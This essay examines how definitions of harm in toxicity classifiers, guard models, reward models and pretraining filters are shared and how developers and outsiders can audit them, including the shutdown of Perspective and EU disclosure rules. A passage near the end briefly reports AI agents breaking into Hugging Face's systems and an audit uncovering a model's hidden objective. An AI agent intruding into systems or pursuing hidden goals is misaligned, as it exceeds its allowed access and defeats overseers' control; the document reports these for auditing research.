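### Narrow, shared, undisclosed and irreversible

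A definition can be hard to reverse without being narrow, shared or secret, and each of those properties can also occur alone. A forum that blocks posts containing any of ten published swear words has a narrow definition, but nobody else uses it, everyone can read it, and the forum can drop it in a minute. The BeaverTails labels are shared, since a moderation model and a cost model were both trained on them, but their 14 categories are public and cover far more than swearing, and anyone can train a new classifier on other labels.

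*HiveTraceGuard-Pro* lists 14 categories of harm and withholds a fifteenth, which accounts for 2,948 rows of its data. Outsiders can't judge whether that category is too narrow, but an operator can still retrain the guard. Anthropic published how its experimental filter for weapons information works, but a model trained on the filtered corpus can't learn what the filter removed without further training.

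These problems need different remedies. Publishing a guideline ends the secrecy but doesn't make a pretraining filter any easier to undo. A guard that an operator can reconfigure in an hour may still miss half the harms that matter.

### Why researchers stayed with Perspective

Researchers faced no technical barrier to replacing Perspective, and Hartmann and colleagues explain its long dominance partly by path dependence, in which earlier choices make later ones harder to change. Perspective was free, responded within a tenth of a second and covered 18 languages, and Google's name made it credible. After RealToxicityPrompts and HELM adopted it, a team that switched to another classifier could no longer compare its results with earlier ones, and each new study that used Perspective made switching harder.

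Reused labels made Jigsaw's definition of toxicity hard to abandon, even for teams that tried. Teams that switched to Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, got a different classifier but much the same definition, because Detoxify was trained on Jigsaw's labels.

Some researchers may have kept using Perspective because they had nothing better, rather than because of lock-in. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a study in which Perspective outperformed academic hate speech classifiers on real-world data, although it still performed poorly. A literature review can't show how much of Perspective's continued use was due to habit and how much to merit, so path dependence is plausible, but its effect hasn't been measured.

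### What ends on 31 December 2026

After that date, nobody will be able to score a text with Perspective, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with migration. Its stated reasons for the shutdown, advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, are unrelated to how Perspective defines toxicity.

Researchers will no longer be able to add a new model to a Perspective-based leaderboard on equal terms, or check an old score. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million snippets from 77 datasets. They published the scores with record identifiers but without the texts, some of which may no longer be available on their original platforms.

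The effects of past use will outlast the service. A corpus filtered with Perspective stays filtered, and models trained on it still lack whatever the filter removed. Detoxify and the Dolma filter will keep applying what they learned from Jigsaw's annotators. Anyone who collects the original texts could also train a new classifier to imitate the scores saved in the archive. Hartmann and colleagues want people to use the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

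The closure may make the definition harder to correct. While the service ran, Jigsaw could retrain one model and change the scores for every user. From January, whoever maintains each derived classifier will have to correct it separately. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release its models and annotation guidelines, which would at least let others see the definition their classifiers inherited.

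### Definitions that change without notice

Perspective's users depended on one service, so they couldn't easily change its definition of harm (lock-in). Jigsaw also updated the service without always telling them, so the definition sometimes changed without their knowledge (drift).

Drift is easy to miss when a developer reaches a classifier through an endpoint, an online address that takes in text and returns scores, because the provider can replace the model without any change to the developer's code. Hartmann and colleagues criticize OpenAI's moderation service for this, saying that developers reach it through a single name ending in "latest". However, OpenAI's documentation describes a dated version, omni-moderation-2024-09-26, which developers can record.

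If everyone uses a fixed version of a classifier, results stay comparable, but that version will miss new slurs and coded insults. Hartmann and colleagues accept that Perspective needed retraining for this reason, but object to the lack of version numbers and change logs.

Replacing the classifier with a written policy doesn't prevent drift either. An operator can edit the text without keeping the old version, or keep the text and change the model that applies it. Changing the model made a great difference in Mendu and colleagues' experiment.

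### Guards that read a policy

If a guard model takes its policy as input at run time, changing the definition should only require editing text. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma accept a policy in the prompt, though each was trained on its own taxonomy. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is meant to apply whatever policy a developer writes. *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026) and *SingGuard* (2026) describe guards with a default taxonomy that operators can narrow, extend or replace with their own rules.

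In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten general-purpose models and three specialised safety models would follow edited safety policies. One edited policy treated any mention of self-harm as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another treated every mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even a question about where to find help. On 779 examples in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5%. Even if all those changes were correct, at least one example in ten kept an outdated verdict.

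Under the original policy, the models were about as accurate without the policy text as with it. A developer who tests a guard only on a conventional policy therefore can't tell whether the guard uses the policy text.

The models could follow unfamiliar rules, and most had no trouble applying a policy that banned only ball sports. When the researchers kept the altered definitions but asked for "1" or "2" instead of "safe" or "unsafe", the models changed more than twice as many verdicts. Their earlier training about what to call unsafe, rather than the difficulty of the instructions, probably kept them from applying the altered definitions more often. The test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since surpassed.

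Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) ran a more precise test in *LPG*. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to read policies, did so in only 36%. When the researchers deleted the entire policy, all three set-ups called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard apparently flags a text only when it is given some policy, but often does so even if that policy lacks the rule that the text breaks. Reordering the rules also lowered its accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. It still applied the full policy much better than Qwen3-4B without reasoning, with an F1 of 56.6% against 26.9%.

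*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 random posts from the social network Bluesky. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own taxonomy and 0.24 with Bluesky's policy in the prompt. The general-purpose Llama 4 model on which the guard is based scored 0.44 with the same policy. Shieldstral, a Mistral guard designed for changing policies, flagged 34% of the posts, while human annotators found 2.7% unsafe.

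Those 2.7% are only about 27 posts, so a few decisions either way would shift the F1 scores. Guards built for chatbots may also just be bad at social media posts with pictures. More detailed instructions clearly helped the general-purpose models, roughly halving the number of flags and raising F1 by up to 25% compared with bare descriptions of the labels.

A guard model can still make wrong decisions when given only the relevant rule. In *BabelSafe* (2026), gpt-oss-safeguard-20B received the applicable rule with each query and still flagged 27% of the harmless queries in the basic test.

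Models are particularly weak at applying rules with exceptions, such as "slurs are harmful unless people use them for their own group". *SafePyramid* tests models on three kinds of policy by asking them to list every rule that a conversation breaks and no others. The table shows how often the list was exactly right.

| Policy | GPT-5.5 | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, whole policy at once | gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, one rule at a time |
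|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Similar rules about invented concepts | 12.9% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

Exact match is a strict standard. The simplest policies have about 16 rules, and a model that judged each one correctly 96% of the time, independently, would get the whole list right in only 52% of cases (0.96¹⁶). But longer policies alone don't explain the fall from 38.6% to 2.0%, because checking one rule at a time brings the figure back up to 42.3%. The guard can apply an exception when someone has picked out the relevant rules for it. Checking rules one at a time requires about 29 checks per conversation instead of one.

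### Rewards and filters built for change

Jiang and colleagues built a reward model that takes a policy as input along with the answer it scores. It flagged 84.3% of answers that each broke one category of a policy. After they deleted that category, it still flagged 71.8%. When they replaced the category with a rule that explicitly allowed such content, the figure fell to 13.5%. Deleting a ban may therefore change little, and an operator who wants to permit something would do better to write an explicit permission. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the model retains some bias towards common safety norms.

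The configurable reward model was also used to train a small Mistral model for policies that the reward model had not seen, including one for an Arab publisher. The Mistral model scored 3.60 on a combined measure of safety and helpfulness, compared with 3.48 when Llama 3.1 provided the reward and 2.76 when Llama Guard 3 did. The advantage over Llama 3.1 came from helpfulness, because safety was lower (0.77 against 0.92). A configurable reward model removes the need to collect new annotations and retrain the reward model, but the language model still needs another round of training for each new policy.

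In *PAM*, Fatehkia, Altinisik and colleagues (2025) put the policy back into a filter's weights but automate most of the work. Language models write prompts and answers for each rule, a panel of models scores how well the answers comply, and a small model learns to predict a separate score for each rule. The filter had a higher F1 than gpt-oss-safeguard on a rule about respecting vegan diets (0.88 against 0.77), but a lower one on a rule about content for children under 13 (0.63 against 0.68). It ran 5 to 100 times faster than guards that read a policy each time. Adding a rule requires new data and training, though no human annotators, so the method is practical only if policies change as rarely as Fatehkia and colleagues assume.

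These methods make guards and rewards cheaper to change. They do nothing for text that a pretraining filter has already removed.

### The case for a single definition

A fixed policy can make a guard faster and more accurate. In Reflection AI's tests, its guard caught 78.6% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged no more than 5% of harmless ones. The best competitor, which was given Reflection AI's policy in its prompt, caught 66.1% and needed several times as much computation. Reflection AI also built the benchmark, which may have favoured its own guard. On public benchmarks, the best general-purpose model was slightly ahead, even after Reflection AI removed labels that conflicted with its policy.

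Those conflicts are an argument for a common definition. Two judge models agreed that about 16% of the public labels were wrong under Reflection AI's policy, so a benchmark score partly measures whose definition a guard has learned. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) takes its categories from MLCommons, on the grounds that verdicts under home-made categories can't be compared or cited.

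A single definition is also more predictable. Users who learn what one product blocks can expect the same from another, and verdicts don't depend on the order in which an operator listed the rules. It can make responsibility clearer too. If hundreds of operators write their own policies, a user with a complaint first has to find out whose rule was applied. A single owner is easier to identify, provided the owner has published the definition.

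The best argument for sharing one definition of harm is that a developer can correct an error in one place. If a guideline wrongly treats reclaimed slurs as abuse, one set of new labels can be used to correct the moderation model, the reward model and the pretraining filter. Three separate guidelines would need three corrections, and somebody may forget one. Even with a shared definition, the correction takes effect at different times. The moderation model could allow a friendly post containing a reclaimed slur within days of being retrained. The language model might avoid writing such a post until its next round of reinforcement learning, and might misinterpret one until somebody trains a model on the pages that the old filter removed.

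## How to audit a harm definition across the stages

Most of an audit needs only good records and annotators. The auditor writes down which definition each stage uses, collects texts that the definitions label differently, and has annotators relabel samples of real text. To measure how much each stage contributes, the developer also has to train models with different definitions and have independent judges grade them, which costs far more.

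### Record what each stage uses

The record has one column for each stage. The entries below are invented.

| | Pretraining filter | Reward | Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | Toxicity rules, 2023 | Toxicity rules, 2023 | Nine-category policy, fourth edition |
| Label lineage | Crowd workers | Crowd workers | A language model, with staff correcting texts that classifier 1.2 had flagged |
| Classifier version | 1.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
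| Threshold | 0.5 per sentence, page dropped at 20% | None (raw score) | 0.8 |
| Owner | Data team | Alignment team | Product team |

The filter and the reward use the same weights, which is the tightest of the four levels of sharing. The guard has its own guideline, version and owner, but it still depends on classifier 1.2 because staff corrected the guard's labels only where 1.2 had raised a flag. A harm that 1.2 misses could therefore have stayed mislabelled in the guard's training data. Version numbers alone would not show that link, so the lineage entry should trace the labels back to whoever made the first judgements.

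The record should include how much text the classifier reads, because a limit such as Perspective's 501 characters changes the operational definition without changing any name. "Unknown" is an acceptable entry and much better than a guess. The owner is whoever can change the definition, and the other teams need to know when it changes.

Hartmann and colleagues point to EleutherAI's evaluation harness, a widely used program for testing language models, as a working example of this kind of record. Every task in the harness has a version number. Contributors raise it whenever they make a change that breaks comparison with earlier results, and they log the date and a description of the change. A developer could keep the same kind of record for a labelling guideline or the policy in a guard's prompt.

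### Find the texts on which the definitions differ

Next, the auditor compares the guidelines clause by clause. One guideline may match a clause in the other, extend it, make an exception to it or not cover the subject. Gaps need the most care because annotators fill them with their own judgement. Small words can also change a clause's meaning, as Perspective's "and" and "or" showed.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of speech that are good candidates for the audit: implicit hate, which demeans a group through stereotypes, irony or coded language without using a slur; counter-speech, which opposes hate and often repeats its wording; and reclaimed slurs.

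Suppose guideline A counts any slur as harmful and has no clause on stereotypes. Guideline B allows people to use a slur for their own group, but counts stereotypes as harmful however politely they are expressed. The post about friendships then goes in the disagreement set, labeled harmful under A and harmless under B. A courteous claim that some ethnic group is less intelligent also goes in, with the labels reversed. The set needs both kinds because if it held only texts that only A labels harmful, a classifier that flags nothing would match B perfectly.

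The auditor also needs control texts, some harmful and some harmless, on which A and B agree. If a classifier gets many of these wrong, it has a problem that a new guideline won't fix.

The auditor should also run both classifiers on the same text and collect the differences, because comparing guidelines doesn't show how the classifiers behave. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's web samples, profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and the fastText classifier flagged 2,649, but profanity-check caught only about 948 of fastText's (35.8%). The two disagreed on roughly 2,900 sentences, three quarters of all those flagged by either. Many of these differences probably come from thresholds or ordinary mistakes, so the auditor has to sort them by clause before drawing conclusions about the definitions. This comparison also can't detect harm that both classifiers miss.

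### Relabel kept and removed text

The disagreement set is unusual by design, so it can't show how often the differences matter in practice. To estimate that, the auditor draws random samples from both the text each stage kept and the text it removed. For the reward model, these are high-scoring and low-scoring answers, and for the guard, they are answers it passed and answers it blocked. New annotators then label the samples under a different guideline, without knowing what the classifier decided.

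Having new annotators relabel texts under a different guideline changes the people as well as the instructions. To separate the two effects, a control group of new annotators labels some of the same texts under the original guideline. If the control group reverses 8% of the original decisions and the group with the different guideline reverses 25%, about 17 of those 25 percentage points are due to the instructions.

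The number of texts depends on the precision the auditor wants. To estimate a rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, a random sample needs about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

texts. For a rate of 10% and a margin of 3 points, that is 3.84 × 0.09 / 0.0009, or about 384. If the auditor has no idea of the rate in advance, the safe assumption is 50%, which requires 1,067. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so 384 pages are enough for a million pages or ten billion.

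Every group and language that gets its own error rate needs its own sample. Four groups in three languages, with kept and removed text sampled separately, make 24 samples and 9,216 texts. The difference between two groups' error rates is less certain than either rate. If each rate has a margin of 3 points, the difference has a margin of about 4.2 (3 × √2), so a difference between error rates of 10% and 13% could be due to chance. The auditor should also specify whether a "group" means the people who wrote the texts or the people the texts are about, since it is often unknown who wrote a web page.

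An auditor can estimate the share of mistaken removals directly from a sample of removed text. A sample of kept text is less informative because harm is usually rare there. If 384 sampled pages of kept text include no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 0.8% (roughly 3/384), or eight million pages in a corpus of a billion.

Auditors can learn more from the same number of labels by sampling heavily where harm is more likely, then weighting each group's result by its share of pages. In an invented example, 95% of kept pages score below 0.1 and the other 5% score between 0.1 and the threshold. Annotators label 400 pages from each band and find one harmful page in the lower band and 40 in the upper. The estimated share of harmful pages is 0.95 × 1/400 + 0.05 × 40/400, or 0.74%. About a third of that estimate depends on the one page in the lower band. An auditor who is worried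 about harms that the classifier confidently misses needs a much larger sample from that band.

### Swap the definitions stage by stage

Relabelling can identify a classifier's errors, but it doesn't show what a language model learns from them. To find that out, the developer has to build systems that differ only in their definitions of harm. Two filters produce two corpora, and each corpus needs its own pretraining run. Training both pretrained models with each of two rewards gives four post-trained models, and running each of those behind either of two guards gives eight systems. The two corpora should be the same size, because otherwise the model pretrained on the more strictly filtered corpus would also be trained on less text.

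All numbers in the following table are invented. Definition A counts every slur as harmful, while under definition B that depends on who is speaking. The last column is the share of harmless requests from the disagreement set that fail. A request fails if the model refuses or misreads it, or if the guard blocks the exchange.

| Filter | Reward | Guard | Failed requests (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
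| A | A | A | 60% |
| A | A | B | 45% |
| A | B | A | 52% |
| A | B | B | 20% |
| B | A | A | 58% |
| B | A | B | 41% |
| B | B | A | 50% |
| B | B | B | 8% |

Relative to the top row, changing only the filter lowers the failure rate by 2 points, changing only the reward by 8, and changing only the guard by 15. Those add up to 25 points, but changing all three together lowers it by 52. A developer who tried one change at a time would conclude that the definition accounts for less than half of the failures it causes.

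The difference comes from requests that fail for more than one reason. With definition B everywhere, 8% of requests still fail. Restoring the old reward raises the failure rate by 33 points, restoring the old guard raises it by 42, and restoring both raises it by only 50. So 25% of requests (33 + 42 − 50) would fail under either one alone, and the developer has to change both to fix them. This is the same overlap as in the earlier model of shared errors, here measured by experiment. The calculation assumes that each request fails for the same reasons in every system, which can only be roughly true because a model trained with a different reward also writes different answers.

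Each stage's average effect is the mean of four comparisons between systems that differ only at that stage. Changing the guard improves results by 15, 32, 17 and 42 points, an average of 26.5. The average improvement is 18.5 points for the reward model and 5 for the filter. These averages don't show how the stages interact. With the old filter, changing the reward model improves results by 8 points when the guard is old and by 25 when it is new. The 17-point difference measures how much the effects of these two stages depend on each other.

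The filter's effect is the smallest and the least certain, because it depends on only two pretraining runs. Pretraining the same model twice on the same corpus, from different random starting points, might also shift the result by a couple of points. Three runs per filter would roughly show how large that variation is, but would require six pretraining runs, 12 post-trained models and 24 systems.

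The developer needs a second table for harmful requests. A system that answered everything would do very well in the table above.

### Grade with people and a separate classifier

The classifier that grades the eight systems should not be trained on the same annotations as the classifiers that shaped them, or it will probably miss the same things. Classifiers with different names and makers can still share annotations. Detoxify would be a poor check on a model filtered with Perspective, because both go back to Jigsaw's annotations. In their Perspective paper, Hartmann and colleagues propose a rule that no instrument should both label training data and grade the models built from it.

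People should grade a random sample of answers from each system without knowing which system wrote them. The classifier can then grade the sample and the remaining answers, and comparing its grades with the human ones shows how far to trust it on this kind of text. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained small networks to detect lies by language models. With the most data and access, these detectors averaged an AUC of 0.99 on the type of lie in their training data, but 0.67 on new types. A harm classifier trained on forum comments could lose accuracy on a chatbot's answers in a similar way, although detecting harmful text is a different task from detecting lies.

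The human graders also need a guideline, and no guideline is neutral between A and B. Graders who follow A may prefer the system built on A. The most useful report therefore gives results under both guidelines, so that readers can tell which failures depend on the choice of definition and which count as failures under either.

### What the full design costs

The human labour is manageable. The audit covers 9,216 texts, a control sample of 384, and 384 answers from each of the eight systems. With three annotators per item, it needs about 38,000 judgements, or roughly 630 hours of work at a minute each.

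Pretraining is the part that takes the most compute. The compute it needs grows roughly with the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with a hundredth of the parameters and a hundredth of the text needs about a ten-thousandth as much. A developer that would never pretrain its flagship model twice could run the whole design on small models and repeat it several times.

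A small model is an imperfect substitute for a large one. It may be unable to translate or write captions, so requests fail for reasons unrelated to harm. It may also be too weak to learn a dialect from either corpus, which would hide the filter's effect. A large model might learn enough from the few pages that the strict filter leaves, or it might lose more because it could have learned more from the removed pages. I would trust a small experiment more to show which definition does better than to show the size of the difference, and I would want to see the same result at two or three model sizes.

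The developer can also audit the flagship with less training by keeping the existing pretrained model and swapping only the reward model and the guard. This takes two post-trained models and four systems, which are the first four rows of the invented table. Those rows show that the reward model and guard depend on each other, but not that a different filter would lower the failures from 20% to 8%. For the filter, the developer can at least run both versions on the same pages and compare what they remove. Stranisci and Hardmeier did this with seven filters and left the effect on trained models to future work.

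Published experiments cover parts of the full design. Welbl and colleagues ran a complete two-stage comparison of models with a training filter, an output filter, both and neither. But they turned the filters on and off instead of swapping definitions, and they had no reward stage. Ball and Haupt tried several guards as both reward and filter, but paired each reward with the matching filter, so their results can't separate the effects of the two stages. Neither study ran all eight combinations, though somebody else may have, perhaps inside a company.

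### What outsiders can measure

People outside the company can send texts to a classifier and count its mistakes, though they can't swap anything. *Lost in Moderation* tested the moderation services of OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon with over five million queries from four datasets. All five under-flagged implicit hate, especially against LGBTQIA+ people. They over-flagged counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and texts about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, and frequently treated identity words such as "black" as signs of hate. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the others.

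Five services from different companies make similar mistakes, possibly because their training labels have a common origin, because the same words are associated with abuse across the web, or because these texts are hard for any classifier. The audit doesn't show which explanation is right. Its error counts also depend on the labels in the four datasets, which have their own guidelines. The researchers could find a model date for only two of the five services, so a later team might not be testing the same classifiers.

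Queries to moderation services are cheap. Microsoft charged $0.40 per thousand calls, or $400 for a million texts. Perspective was free, but at its standard limit of one query per second, a million texts took 11.5 days. OpenAI's free service allowed 25 queries per second, so a million texts took about 11 hours.

In a later paper, Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, reduce the number of queries. They measure a classifier's AUC separately for texts about two groups and estimate the gap between the two figures. The method works as follows:

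1. The auditor takes a pool of texts with known labels and groups, and sends a small, balanced sample to the classifier.
2. The auditor trains two stand-in models. Both must reproduce the scores received so far, within a set tolerance, but training makes the gap between groups as large as possible in one and as small as possible in the other.
3. These two gaps serve as upper and lower bounds on the real one. If they are close enough together, the auditor stops and reports the midpoint.
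4. If they aren't, the auditor sends the texts on which the two stand-ins disagree most, and returns to step 2.

On the Civil Comments data, this method took an average of 144 queries to get within 0.02 of the true gap, compared with 5,956 for ordinary balanced sampling. The researchers tested it on a classifier running on their own machines, not a commercial service, and had flipped some of the classifier's training labels to create a large gap of about 0.14. In a second test, GPT-4.1-mini inferred people's occupations from short biographies, and the gap was only 0.02 to 0.045. The method needed 340 queries instead of 1,748. With a looser tolerance of 0.05, the advantage shrank to 148 queries against 212.

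At Microsoft's price, 5,956 queries would cost $2.38, so avoiding most of them saves little when the target is a moderation service. The method also needs repeated training on GPUs and a pool of about 50,000 labelled texts. It makes more sense when the target is a whole chatbot with expensive or slow answers, or when an auditor wants to check many groups and languages after every update.

An AUC gap can also miss a serious kind of bias. If a classifier adds 0.3 to the score of every text in a dialect, the ranking within the dialect doesn't change, and neither does the AUC gap. But a filter with a threshold of 0.5 now removes a harmless text that would otherwise have scored 0.3. Auditors should therefore also compare false alarms at the operator's threshold. The researchers expect their approach to extend to such measures.

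Several auditors can combine their results without sharing private messages. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026), each auditor queries a language model with its own texts and shares only the totals. If one finds 40 flags among 400 texts about a group and another finds 120 among 600, the joint rate is 16%. Both need to have queried the same version of the model. A higher flag rate for one group doesn't by itself prove that the flags are wrong.

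### Tracing a refusal to its stage

Suppose a chatbot declines to translate the post about friendships. The guard may have blocked the request or the finished translation, reinforcement learning may have trained the model to refuse, or the operator's standing instructions may forbid slurs. The user often sees the same short apology in each case. If the chatbot translates the post but turns it into an insult, a pretraining filter may have removed similar posts, or the model may simply be weak.

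Counting refusals doesn't show whether the guard or the model is responsible for them. Suppose two products each refuse 12% of requests. In one, the guard blocks all of those requests, and the model would have answered everything. In the other, the model refuses them and the guard blocks nothing. If both products use the same apology, auditors can't tell them apart, however many queries they send.

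Outsiders can get some clues about which stage caused a refusal. An answer that disappears halfway through suggests a guard. If the same request succeeds on some attempts, a guard that checks only the prompt is an unlikely cause, since it should normally give the same prompt the same score. Some developers also offer their moderation classifier as a separate service. According to *Lost in Moderation*, ChatGPT uses OpenAI's classifier to filter hate speech, so if the public service passes a text that ChatGPT refuses, the cause is probably elsewhere. If the service flags the text, the classifier still may not be the cause, because the model might have refused anyway and the product may use a different version or threshold.

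Open-weight models are easier to examine because anyone can run them without a guard. If the developer has also released the pretrained model, outsiders can compare it with the final model to see what post-training changed. They still can't tell how a different pretraining filter would have affected either model.

Goyal and colleagues found that extra queries can't always make up for missing access. They trained 1,500 small classifiers and tested whether a detector could tell if a developer had reported a classifier's real response to a query or substituted its response to a different query. When the detector saw only yes-or-no answers, its AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance, regardless of the number of queries or the detector's size. Access to the raw score raised the AUC by 0.08 on average, access to the classifier's last internal layer added another 0.06, and access to the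 first added another 0.05.

When the task was to estimate a gap between two groups, the result was nearly the opposite. More queries and a larger estimator helped most, while access to the internals reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03. That makes sense because the gap is a difference between average outputs. The classifiers in both tests took only five numbers as input, so the exact figures won't apply to chatbots. But outsiders can probably show that a product treats groups unequally much more easily than they can explain why.

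Goyal and colleagues also cite an exercise in which one team had a model's weights and training data while another had only query access. Only the first team uncovered the model's hidden objective. Investigators can have even less access in practice. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to the same paper. They could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't public. An auditor working on those terms could not swap a reward model.

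### Ten requirements and an archive of scores

In their paper on the end of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor, five technical and five about governance. Each is meant to address a failure they found in Perspective.

| Requirement | What the successor's makers should do |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric behind every result, with a fixed version |
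| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops being reliable |
| Contextuality | Let the tool take account of the speaker, the target and the earlier conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
| Multilinguality | Test and report every language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source, free of any one company and separate from what it evaluates |
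| Transparency | Open the weights, training data, annotation rules and annotator demographics to auditors |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with affected communities and preserve their disagreements |
| Accountability | Have outsiders audit it continuously, and publish the findings and corrections |
| Sustainability | Spread the funding across several institutions |

These ten requirements would help a great deal with an audit across stages. A classifier that met the ones for reproducibility and transparency would come with most of the records an audit starts from, and an independent classifier could be used to grade the finished systems. But the requirements cover the classifiers themselves, not how developers use them. A company could use a classifier that meets all ten for pretraining filtering, reward and moderation, grade the finished systems with another tool, and still not have to tell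 anyone that the three stages share a definition.

Some of the requirements also conflict with each other or with a user's purpose. A tool that accounts for who is speaking has to process more personal data, often about vulnerable people, and Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that this constraint is unsolved. A score based on agreement suits a researcher studying public opinion better than an operator who has decided to ban all slurs.

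Hartmann and colleagues judge that no available classifier is both reproducible and valid in their sense. Their judgment on reproducibility seems a little strict for open-weight guards, because a user can download one, save the policy prompt and always run the same version. Evidence of where the guard works and where it doesn't is harder for the user to supply, and its absence is the more serious gap. The paper admits that its requirements are untested and that it hasn't estimated their cost. It offers precedents for the governance requirements. In 2022, for instance, Meta handed its testing platform Dynabench to MLCommons instead of closing it.

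The archive of Perspective scores is more immediately useful. It has 6,162,826 records, and Perspective scored 5,897,618 (95.7%) of them. Most failures are in languages Perspective didn't support, such as Turkish and Finnish. Each scored record includes the time of the query and six scores, one for toxicity and five for narrower attributes. Almost a third of the records come from Civil Comments, and two German-language datasets appear twice, so an average over the whole archive would mean little.

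An auditor can use the archive to compare a new classifier with Perspective on the same texts and quickly collect those on which they disagree. The archive includes 196,759 records from the Pile, which are closer to a pretraining filter's input than forum comments are. But it contains no scores for new text, and it can't show exactly what a developer's filter removed in 2021, because Jigsaw has retrained Perspective since then. Even the archived scores, collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026, could come from more than one version.

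### What EU rules make developers disclose

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. Developers have to describe data from every stage of training, including alignment, but several details needed for an audit are optional.

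The closest match is a section on removing illegal content, where developers give a "general description" of measures such as keyword lists and classifiers, without having to reveal business practices or trade secrets. Much of what a toxicity filter removes is rude but legal, so a developer could reasonably leave such a filter out of the description. The section also excludes data selection meant to make a model more capable, which probably covers many quality filters. Developers report the size of their data after processing, so readers can't calculate how much the filters removed. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra, which lists measures the company "may" use, might therefore be as specific as the form requires.

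If a developer trains a model on feedback from another general-purpose model on the market, it has to name the other model in the summary. It doesn't have to name a model that it used only to clean data. The summary could therefore list a language model as a source of rewards but omit its use as a pretraining filter. Developers also have to describe data that they paid people to label, but not the guideline those people followed. The summary doesn't cover a guard that runs only after release, because the guard isn't part of training.

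Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for these summaries in January 2026. They found four, from Hugging Face, the Swiss AI Initiative, SpeakLeash and Bria AI, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI, although OpenAI has since published one. The Swiss summary, for the Apertus models, got full marks for its section on data processing, but the marks reflect how well the developers completed the form, which has no field for a threshold or a labelling guideline.

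Regulators can request information that isn't public. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand technical documents, evaluate models, access them where necessary and order corrections, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. Developers who break the rules on summaries risk a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could in principle use these powers to request the guideline, lineage, version and threshold for every stage of a model.

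The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires the largest online platforms to undergo regular independent audits. These audits concern how a platform treats its users' content, so they could cover a moderation classifier, but not the pretraining filter of a language model that another company built.

Members of the public can also report suspected breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office. Someone whose translation request fails could try this, but would first need to know which company's classifier was responsible and which rule it might have broken.
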